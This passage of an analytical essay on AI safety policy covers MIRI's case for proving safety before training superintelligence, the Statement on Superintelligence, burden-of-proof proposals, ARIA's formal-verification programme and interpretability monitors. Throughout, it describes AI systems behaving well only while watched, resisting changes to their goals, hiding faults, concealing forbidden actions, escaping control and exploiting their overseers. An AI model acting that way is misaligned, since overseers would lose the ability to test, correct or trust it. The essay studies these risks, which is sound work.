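The conclusion needs premises 2, 3 and 4. Premise 1 only makes the rule urgent, since nobody loses anything from a ban on something that can't be built. Premise 5 is the source of MIRI's extreme pessimism. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response, but gives no end date. The rule doesn't require an estimate anywhere near that high. Someone who estimates the risk at 2% and will tolerate only 0.1% accepts premise 4 as firmly as Yudkowsky does.

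Premise 6 determines whom the rule must bind. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. If so, a careful company that stops on its own achieves very little. He added that even an agreement among all the powerful developers would only delay the problem, unless both hardware and software progress halted worldwide. MIRI therefore asks for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, and says that oversight in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough.

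Most of the dispute is about premise 3. MIRI compares testing an AI to deciding whether to give someone great power after watching them play a board game, when they know they are being watched. An AI with bad aims has an obvious reason to behave well until it can take over, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could deliberately produce later problems early, in a laboratory. But they would have to foresee all the really dangerous problems, produce them, and find solutions that still worked on the more powerful system. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, all three would succeed only about half the time.

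A commenter under *AGI Ruin* replied that many alignment researchers expect a different course of events, in which no project gets far ahead and there is plenty of early evidence of misalignment, perhaps including smaller disasters. Christiano, who has argued with Yudkowsky about this at length, is one of them. On this view, developers get many informative failures before any fatal one, and premise 3 is much too strong. But smaller disasters don't remove the problem entirely, because at some point an AI will have a real opportunity to take over for the first time, and the earlier failures help only if their lessons still apply. How much they would help is an empirical question that the argument from computer security can't settle.

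### Why the condition covers training

Yudkowsky argues that training a dangerous AI can be irreversible even if the company does not release it, because training a neural network involves running it. The developers have the network produce outputs, score them and use the scores to adjust the network. If the network has become capable enough to manipulate the people who read its outputs, or to break into other computers and build something smarter than itself, the critical try has already happened. In *AGI Ruin* he points out that nobody can train a lethally dangerous system to be safe by checking whether its outputs kill the operators.

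Correcting the system later may also be difficult. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that an AI pursuing a goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because it would no longer pursue the original goal after the change. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong aim might therefore hide the fault or prevent the repair. Developers may not know in advance when an AI will become this capable, and MIRI thinks the point of no return is so hard to predict that humanity would probably not survive waiting for clear signs of danger. If that point comes before release, a rule that takes effect at release would be too late.

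Applying the condition this early makes it much harder to satisfy. Before training there is no finished system to examine, so the argument for safety has to be about the training process. As a rough example, Yudkowsky says a developer should be able to replace "my AI won't want to kill anyone" with a claim that a certain kind of training only ever reaches networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties would work out how to kill its programmers. He admits that even this is too vague and too close to restating the original hope. Nobody can yet specify those properties for a powerful AI.

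Developers could ease the difficulty by training in stages and meeting the condition again before each large increase in capability. They would then have a real system to study at every stage. But the argument for the next stage would still have to cover abilities the current system lacks, which brings back the dispute over premise 3.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released a less technical version of the demand in a statement signed by scientists and other public figures (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

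The Statement's prohibition applies to development, so it covers training as well as release. Its two conditions are necessary for lifting the prohibition, but meeting them would not lift it automatically. Public support is a separate requirement from safety, so a perfectly safe superintelligence that the public rejected would remain forbidden. The Statement also requires a scientific consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely, while MIRI's minimum condition in *The Problem* is a consensus that we *can* build it without destroying ourselves. If scientists agreed that a safe method exists but doubted that companies in a hurry would use it, as they might, that would meet MIRI's minimum but not the Statement's.

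Scientific consensus also differs from proof. A proof would show that a conclusion about a system follows from stated premises. Scientists could reach a consensus based on experiments and still be wrong. They could also agree that something is safe while accepting a small remaining risk, as they do with vaccines. The Statement gives no number for that risk and does not specify how broad the consensus must be.

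Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and the other ten put it at 20%. Many people would call that a broad consensus that the project is safe, yet the average estimate is about 2%. Someone who follows the consensus would go ahead, but someone who trusts the average and would tolerate at most a 0.1% risk would refuse. A worst-case criterion would also forbid the project if the ten dissenters had a plausible account of how it could fail that nobody could rebut.

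Even the definition of superintelligence varies. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The Statement's introduction, quoted in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks. The prohibition would take effect considerably earlier under the first definition.

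Supporters of the Statement interpret it differently. The AI researcher Stuart Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked for more than the Statement does: AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse. In a poll of Americans released by the institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, according to Hardin. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the letter, used the word "proven" when summarizing the same 64%. People who signed or supported the same sentence may therefore have had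 quite different amounts of evidence in mind.

### Who has to prove what

Companies and legislators have not adopted anything as strict as worst-case assurance, though some of their decisions and proposals put the burden of proof on developers. Others put it on whoever wants to stop the developers.

| | Who has to make the case | What they have to show | What happens if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
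| Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic, under its own policy | That the model is well below a dangerous level of capability | Anthropic adds safeguards and releases it |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Anyone who wants to lift the prohibition | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and public support | The prohibition stays |
| Anthropic's leaked draft bill, October 2026 | The US government, in court | A foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm | The model stays available |
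| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November 2026 | Developers | Safeguards for the next level of capability | They stay below the limit |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had used before. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic was concerned that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under its policy, a model gets the stronger safeguards if it reaches a certain threshold of capability, or if the company has not determined that it is sufficiently far below that threshold. Anthropic had determined that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below, but it could not do so for Opus 4. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, saying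 the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

So uncertainty counted against the model, as it would under a worst-case criterion, but the consequence was milder because Anthropic could add safeguards and go ahead. It also didn't have to show that the safeguards would hold in every plausible case. It expected people to discover new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions, and planned to detect and patch them. Yudkowsky thinks this find-and-fix approach will be unavailable for a superintelligence. The approach is easier to justify for human misuse, where one successful jailbreak usually isn't catastrophic, though one that led to a biological weapon could be. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the aim was to make its models harder to misuse and their weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) harder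 to steal, which is separate from preventing misalignment.

A company can also rewrite the rules it sets for itself. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level of its safety scale, by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4, though it said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Outsiders could not hold Anthropic to the original promise.

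A law would be harder to rewrite, but the draft that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress in 2026 puts the burden of proof on the government rather than the developer. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court.

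*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the models. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The evaluators, who might supply much of the government's evidence, could certify themselves and take payment from the company they were evaluating, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

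Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in comments included in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and compared the procedure to urgent court action over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with advanced AI may be permanent. He wants the government to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, and the company to have a quick way to challenge the decision.

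Anthropic's two positions may be consistent, since a company can reasonably hold itself to a stricter rule than it wants officials to be able to enforce, especially if it fears that they would abuse the power. But if premise 3 is true, the imminence requirement is a serious weakness, because the clearest evidence that an AI is about to escape human control may not exist until it is too late to use. Even Mowshowitz's version leaves a model in use until somebody raises the alarm, so it too depends on noticing the danger in time.

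In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a deployment criterion. The Next Web reported that they wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Developers would therefore have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they have the more capable system. How strict this requirement would be depends on what counts as adequate and who decides.

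The flaw with a 2% probability would have very different consequences under these arrangements. A policy like Anthropic's in 2025 would call for more safeguards if the company could not rule the flaw out. Under the leaked bill, the government would probably struggle to convince a court that a 2% possibility was an imminent risk. The Altman and Brockman proposal would stop the developer only if the flaw made the safeguards inadequate. The signatories of the Statement would have to check whether scientists still broadly agreed that the system was safe.

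### Rigour that nobody asks for elsewhere

Calling an AI's safety "unproven" can seem to demand a standard of proof that nobody applies to bridges, medicines or ordinary software. Amber makes a similar complaint in the 2017 dialogue, asking Coral to be reasonable because people can't always get everything they want. Coral replies that Amber is really negotiating with Murphy's Law, since keeping out attackers doesn't get easier when a standard seems excessive. This is a fair answer for a system that is under attack, but it assumes that AI will be like that, which is part of what critics dispute.

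Yudkowsky answers more directly in *AGI Ruin* that he isn't asking for "provable" alignment or absolute certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. He would accept quite poor odds, and thinks a team that could achieve them could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. He thinks present methods are far from achieving even those odds.

Someone with such a high tolerance for risk can still insist on such careful arguments, because being strict about the reasoning doesn't mean requiring the final risk to be close to zero. An argument can need very good premises to deliver even modest odds, since every further premise is another way for it to fail. Coral makes a similar point about software: people with the security mindset sometimes fail, but it gives them a chance that their system will last longer than 24 hours. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's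 sequel to the dialogue, argues that this mindset is most important when a system is so new that its builders have no established practices to copy.

In response, Russell points out that AI developers themselves say their technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction, and he asks whether adequate safety measures are too much to expect. Putting the burden of proof on the maker also has plenty of precedents. Regulators require evidence of safety before a company may sell a new drug or operate a nuclear power plant, and they can keep a drug off the market without anyone having to show that it is about to kill people.

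These precedents are better support for placing the burden of proof on developers than for thinking developers could meet it. A drug company tests a new medicine on a few volunteers, then on more, and stops if something goes wrong. Regulators can demand strong evidence because there is a fairly safe way to collect it. Supporters of the criterion use the first-attempt argument to claim that no such trial exists for a superintelligence, because a trial realistic enough to be informative would also be dangerous.

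Some researchers hope that mathematical guarantees could replace trials. MIRI is much less hopeful about anything that could be ready soon. *The Problem* says that aligning superintelligence could easily take several generations of researchers, and that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail to recognize which solutions were safe. If that is right, requiring assurance first amounts to a ban lasting decades, whereas it would be a short delay if Russell's "adequate safety measures" are only a few years away. A person could reasonably support one and oppose the other.

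## Research programmes that set out to supply guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen co-authors including Bengio and Russell, describes how mathematics might replace trials that are too dangerous to run. It argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, and that tests alone cannot show this. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper proposes civil engineering as a model for AI. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

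### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The aim is a quantitative safety guarantee, a checkable bound on the probability of harm under a stated model of the world. Producing one requires three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings. It must predict the results of the AI's actions in enough detail to tell whether they are safe. The safety specification defines which results are acceptable and how probable the unacceptable ones are allowed to be. The verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

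Without a world model, researchers can only prove facts about the AI's outputs, for example that a controller never sets a voltage above a certain number. Whether that voltage hurts anyone depends on what it is applied to.

ARC wants to work out the probability of catastrophe from the structure of a trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues can instead treat the network as a black box, as long as somebody can prove that what it does is acceptable. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code are enough to check it, so a powerful AI that nobody trusts can search for it. They also suspect that the world is often easier to describe than the AI. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

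"Guaranteed" covers a range of strengths here. The paper grades verifiers from 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Its target is level 8 or higher. Level 8 is still a kind of testing, but with a known limit on how much remains unchecked.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, turns such a guarantee into a deployment rule. In words, it is:

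If, for every plausible starting condition, the probability that the system does something unsafe is at most p, then deploy it.

The rule assumes the worst case for the starting conditions, and p allows some chance of failure under each of them. Dalrymple contrasts it with ordinary evaluations, in which developers release a model if it gives a small enough share of unsafe answers to a finite set of questions.

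Whether a system passes can depend on whether the modellers treat an unknown fact as a matter of chance or as a starting condition. Suppose there is a 2% probability that a grid's circuit breakers share a design fault, that the fault would certainly lead to disaster, and that the risk limit p is 5%. If the model treats the fault as chance, the risk is 2% and the system passes. If "the breakers are faulty" is one of the starting conditions, the rule applies to that case separately, and the system fails because the risk there is 100%. The programme aims for a modelling language that can express both kinds of uncertainty, but someone still has to choose between them.

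### A controller for a power grid

Dalrymple suggests balancing an electricity grid as one application. In a hypothetical town, an AI controller manages a large battery. When demand jumps, the battery has to cover the shortfall until a backup generator starts, or the town loses power. The numbers in this example are invented.

- World model: in any ten-minute period, the probability that demand on the grid rises by more than 30 megawatts is at most one in ten million.
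- Safety specification: the probability of a blackout within a year is at most 1%.
- Verifier: it proves that from every permitted starting state, the controller always keeps enough charge to supply an extra 30 megawatts until the generator is running.

According to the model, a blackout therefore requires a jump of more than 30 megawatts. A year has 52,560 ten-minute periods, so

Probability of a blackout within a year ≤ 52,560 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.5%

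and the controller passes.

The modellers, however, used records from before many residents put solar panels on their roofs. A bank of cloud can now cut the panels' output by 40 megawatts in ten minutes, and the grid has to supply the missing power. If this happens on ten days a year, the town may have ten blackouts a year. The proof is still valid, but the model it relies on doesn't include these panels. Dalrymple lists keeping grid models up to date with new rooftop panels as a task for the programme.

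Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors like this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million for each ten-minute period, the chance that the model goes wrong at least once in a year may be as high as 5%, about ten times the risk of a blackout in the proof. If ε is one in ten thousand, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.5%, and the guarantee is nearly worthless. People have to estimate ε from experience with the model, which brings back some of the personal judgement that the proof was supposed to replace.

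The modellers could also make the model more cautious by assuming that the panels' output can fall from its maximum to zero at any moment, instead of predicting the weather. The new proof would cover every possible cloud, but it would require a much bigger battery. If the panels' maximum is 45 megawatts, the battery would have to be able to supply 75 megawatts instead of 30. The proof still wouldn't cover a faulty software update that makes thousands of electric cars start charging at once, unless the modellers had included that possibility too.

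Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the system while it runs. A monitor compares incoming data with the model's predictions, and if they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving the AI for a limited period and verifying it again afterwards. A shorter period reduces the chance of a model error before the next check, but the chance over a whole year stays the same unless the people doing the checks learn something in between and correct the model.

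The formula for ε treats model errors as accidents, which may be reasonable when modelling clouds. But a powerful AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept could favour plans that pass only because the model is wrong. This is another case of adversarial selection, here acting on the assumptions of the proof. The paper raises a similar problem about specifications. A measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once an AI optimizes for that measure, so the specification may have to be very accurate.

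### Can anyone model enough of the world?

The main published criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has ever proved how an engineered system will behave in the physical world.

One of Dickson's examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make the spacecraft fail. The guarantee didn't cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50% chance of failure to about 40%.

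Dickson thinks the most worrying threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to bound the risk that a given DNA sequence has harmful uses. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help find proofs, but thinks that producing the models and specifications is harder, and that AI able to do that work may arrive too late to be safe.

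Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, replied with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it might be enough to check every pairing of its proteins with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and show that none would let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Like the town's bigger battery, it gives up some benefits to avoid having to predict the details.

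Ammann also says that the approach does not promise 100% safety, and Dickson's criticism is partly wrong on this point. Dickson takes advocates to be claiming failure rates of 0%, but the paper's definition allows a bound such as 1%. Allowing a nonzero bound still doesn't answer Dickson's complaint about the models, because the bound is only as reliable as the model used to derive it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least writes them down. Writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, but it is an advantage because a regulator can challenge an assumption about rooftop solar panels only if someone has stated it.

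They also argue that the most alarming scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, so if AI can be that dangerous, the world must be predictable enough for someone to model. I find this only partly convincing. An AI trying to cause harm needs to predict the results of only one plan, which it can correct as it goes along, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it approves.

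Ammann limits the approach to well-understood fields such as electrical grids and supply chains, and doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. For very capable AI, Ammann suggests asking for a proof that a solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it couldn't hide a message in the details of the solution.

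Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where the paper took shape, complained in a comment on the reply that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also called the agenda "vaporware", asked for a demonstration, and saw no point in planning for monitors if one really had a guarantee.

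The point about monitors seems too harsh to me. A guarantee that depends on a model is quite compatible with a monitor that checks the model for errors. The complaint about scope is much stronger, because a rule that allowed powerful AI only where guarantees exist would, by Ammann's own account, exclude chatbots. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left. Dalrymple's plan aimed for more than 5% of the value that AI could produce without such restrictions, in the hope that this would be enough to make the rule acceptable.

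### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has put £59 million behind the idea. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director, and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that would help people write world models and specifications, search for proofs and let an autonomous AI act only within the limits they had proved safe. In one of the plan's examples, the specification is:

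Probability that someone is harmed who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing < 1 in 10,000

A working gatekeeper for something like a power grid would have been useful in itself, but Dalrymple also wanted it to change how the world deploys AI. He hoped scientists worldwide would agree that people could get substantial benefits from frontier AI while using it only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. These systems would later also be used to defend humanity against rogue AI, until it was safe to release superhuman agents without such limits. Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model suggested that if reaching that point took less than 15 years and earned the 5% along the way, the major players could agree to the plan and stick to it, because none would gain by breaking the agreement alone.

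Machine learning was the second of the programme's three parts. ARIA (2025) planned to give a single organisation £18 million to run this whole part, including training AI to write world models and find proofs. In November 2025 it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably not have chosen any team.

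ARIA then cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and shifted the third part of the programme towards cybersecurity. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. Ammann published a new plan in May 2026.

| | Plan in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for models, specifications and proofs | Assurance for systems that control physical processes | Wider scope, with the £18 million added |
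| Machine learning | One organisation adapts frontier models to the work | Cancelled |
| Applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and similar | Cybersecurity first, other fields later |
| Deployment | Consensus on using powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Less likely in time, so the programme works on society's resilience |

In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann gives two reasons for the changes: AI had progressed faster than expected in the original plan, and timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI, useful for both good and harm, might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI that people choose to put behind it, so if anyone can get a dangerous model without one, a grid operator's proof does not stop a careless or malicious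 user elsewhere.

Fast progress made the proofs in the original plan cheaper, because general-purpose models learned to do work that ARIA had expected to pay for. But it also left less time to reach the agreement that the plan called for, and gave people powerful AI before any agreement existed. Work on the mathematics therefore continued after ARIA had set aside the deployment rule that the mathematics was meant to support. The 2026 plan still includes formal world models, proof certificates and specifications that compare the AI's effects with the effects of doing nothing.

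Someone could accept all of ARIA's reasons and still believe that powerful AI ought to stay behind a gatekeeper, because none of them is that guarantees had proved impossible or that powerful AI had turned out to be safe without them. The reasons also do not show that the gatekeeper would have worked, since ARIA cancelled the machine learning work before anyone had carried it out.

The guarantees are now about software security, though. By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner tries to break what they build. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

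Useful guarantees are much easier to get for software, because it is already a system of symbols and there is less of the physical world to model. HACMS, an American military research programme, showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Writing the proofs was very laborious, but AI can now speed this up.

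The critics liked this part of the agenda from the beginning. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly welcomed using AI to write verified software but said it was no substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann had argued in 2025 that securing all critical software would be a very big achievement even if the approach never reached physical systems. They can both be right, because a verified firewall makes it harder for a rogue AI to shut down the power but doesn't limit the probability that an AI will go rogue or find another way to do harm. The firewall protects people from AI systems that have no guarantee, so such work is sensible to fund if one expects companies to deploy those systems.

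Better proof tools also make Dickson's concern about models and specifications more important. According to Ammann's 2026 plan, as proofs get easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The plan also lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The tools are designed so that nobody has to trust the AI blindly, but the AI's usefulness still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

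### Interpretability and the search for a full explanation

Another possible source of assurance is interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A full explanation of how a model works might reveal dangers that tests miss, and producing one was long the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

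The change came partly because Anthropic's team had found a complete account difficult to reach, and partly because of urgent new work. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models. People who read only a model's output may therefore miss what it is doing. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know how the models were reasoning at the time. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have proved more achievable than a full explanation, and Anthropic already uses them in monitors for its deployed models.

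Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still reduce expected risk considerably, but a monitor that sometimes misses things cannot provide worst-case assurance. ARIA's programme dropped its deployment rule but kept working on proofs, whereas Anthropic's team moved away from seeking a complete explanation because partial tools were useful sooner.

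## The case against worst-case reasoning about AI

Yudkowsky and MIRI draw much of their argument from computer security, and critics reply that training a neural network is very different. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made this reply in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), after Yudkowsky argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of "doom" at around 5%, without defining the term or giving a time frame. Later that year, in *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, excluding misuse. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout and made the objection about contorted solutions, argued in 2022 that a well-motivated AI does not need a flawless judge of its own plans.

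Yudkowsky replied to Pope briefly, and other people wrote fuller replies. He asked Pope for the strongest point in his long post, and objected that Pope should have answered *AGI Ruin* instead of an unrehearsed podcast. When Pope chose a passage about whether current AI improves itself, Yudkowsky said Pope had misunderstood him, as he had only meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it.

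### A technique that works 99% of the time

Pope's main argument about computer security has three steps:

1. Security engineers have to assume the worst because attackers adapt. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, since attackers give up the methods that fail and repeat the ones that work.
2. Training has no such attacker. If developers use a technique to give an AI good values, gradient descent doesn't change its own tendencies in order to defeat the technique.
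3. A technique that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time will therefore go on doing so.

Pope concludes that such a technique would be very close to a full solution. Developers could improve on it, for example by training several models and having them check one another. If three models each have an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, and two bad ones can outvote a good one, the risk falls to about 0.03%. But if the models fail for a shared reason, as with Yudkowsky's seven hidden keys, the risk stays close to 1%.

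Pope adds that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin other kinds of engineering:

| Change | Neural network | Other technology |
|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring parts | Swapping nearby layers costs little performance | Swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense, or a serious weakness |
| Add a piece | Adding together the weight changes from two tasks can make one model good at both | A random addition to a cryptosystem invites a break-in |
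| Double the size | Training usually still works, and larger models are often more robust | A rocket whose fuel tanks someone doubles at random explodes |

These striking facts mostly concern changes that nobody chose in order to do harm. Coral's program in the 2017 dialogue also survives almost every random input, but a few inputs still break it.

Pope reads the security mindset as a claim that intuitions from computer security are "good predictors for the difficulty / value of future alignment research directions", which treats a way of working as a forecast. It also combines difficulty and value, although a research direction can be valuable even if the difficulty it prepares for never arises. A cryptographer, for example, can assume a constant eavesdropper without predicting that there will be one. Showing that training has no attacker therefore doesn't refute the research heuristic,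 though it removes one reason to expect the heuristic to be worth the effort.

Pope's reading fits Yudkowsky better than Christiano, because Yudkowsky sometimes uses these intuitions to make forecasts. In an exchange with Christiano, he doubted that a complicated alignment scheme would work on the first try with only six months of extra effort. He wrote that in a world where it did, generative adversarial networks, a method for training image generators, would also have worked on the first try, and he assumed that they hadn't. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says that they did, after less than 24 hours of work. This removes Yudkowsky's evidence, though it doesn't show that Christiano's scheme would have worked.

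A commenter under Pope's post objected that the AI itself is an intelligence that could work against its developers. Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, so developers have to ask in advance what it might find, even though training itself isn't hostile. Pope agreed that anyone who had created a misaligned AI would face an adversary and need the security mindset. But he denied that this possibility makes present research adversarial, and he wants methods that never create a hostile AI. He acknowledges that Yudkowsky wants this too but thinks it is much harder. They disagree about how often training goes wrong, and the absence of an attacker at the start doesn't settle that question.

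The second step is also less general than it looks. In some training schemes, a "helper" model scores the main model's outputs, and the main model is trained to get higher scores. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that the main model is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper supplies the training signal, or if the main model understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the training objective is largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper is an interpretability tool that inspects the model. A helper that supplies the training signal and judges 99% of outputs correctly may still end up like the defence that stops 99% of attacks, because training favours the outputs it wrongly scores highly. This selection is adversarial even without an attacker, which seriously weakens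 Pope's argument for methods that train on a helper's scores. Whether training produces systems that work against their overseers is an empirical question, and much of the evidence on it dates from 2026.

When failures are accidents, Pope is right that a 99% success rate doesn't decay. But a developer still has to decide whether to accept a 1% chance of failure. Across a hundred independent training runs, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

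### When is a method broken?

Another of Pope's arguments applies to the builder-breaker method. Yudkowsky had said on the podcast that any fool can build a cryptosystem they think will work, and that experts prove themselves by breaking existing ones. Pope replies that this works in security because people can easily check whether an attack has succeeded. In alignment, he says, someone usually produces an argument or an experiment, and then everyone disagrees about what it means.

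In 2001, for example, Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and be rewarded when people were happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope also doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but not for this reason. The objection depends on a powerful AI trying to maximize its reward, but Pope thinks rewards strengthen whatever ways of thinking led to them, and need not make the AI want the reward itself.

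"Optimization demons" are a more testable example. These are hypothetical patterns that persist by exploiting flaws in a search process, such as training. Someone constructed an artificial problem in which gradient descent produced one. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini raised the number of dimensions in the problem from 16 to 1,000, still far fewer than in a real network, and got very different results. These weakly suggested that demons become rarer as the number of dimensions grows, though people interpreted the findings differently.

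This objection is stronger than the claim about attackers. It shows that mistakenly rejecting a training method can set research back, though not that Christiano's method is wrong, since he only asks for a failure story to be plausible. A cryptographer who wrongly believes that an attack breaks a cipher can try the attack and find out, but an alignment researcher who wrongly discards a training method may not find out for years. Mini's experiment suggests that turning failure stories into tests wherever possible would partly remedy this.

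Pope cites a precedent from machine learning, where classical theory led many people to expect that networks with very many parameters would memorize their training data and fail on anything new. Instead, such networks became the basis of modern AI. The theory's guarantees were largely worst-case, so this looks like another example of Roughgarden's point about poor predictions. It also supports Christiano's advice to run experiments alongside theory.

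### Access to the inside of a model

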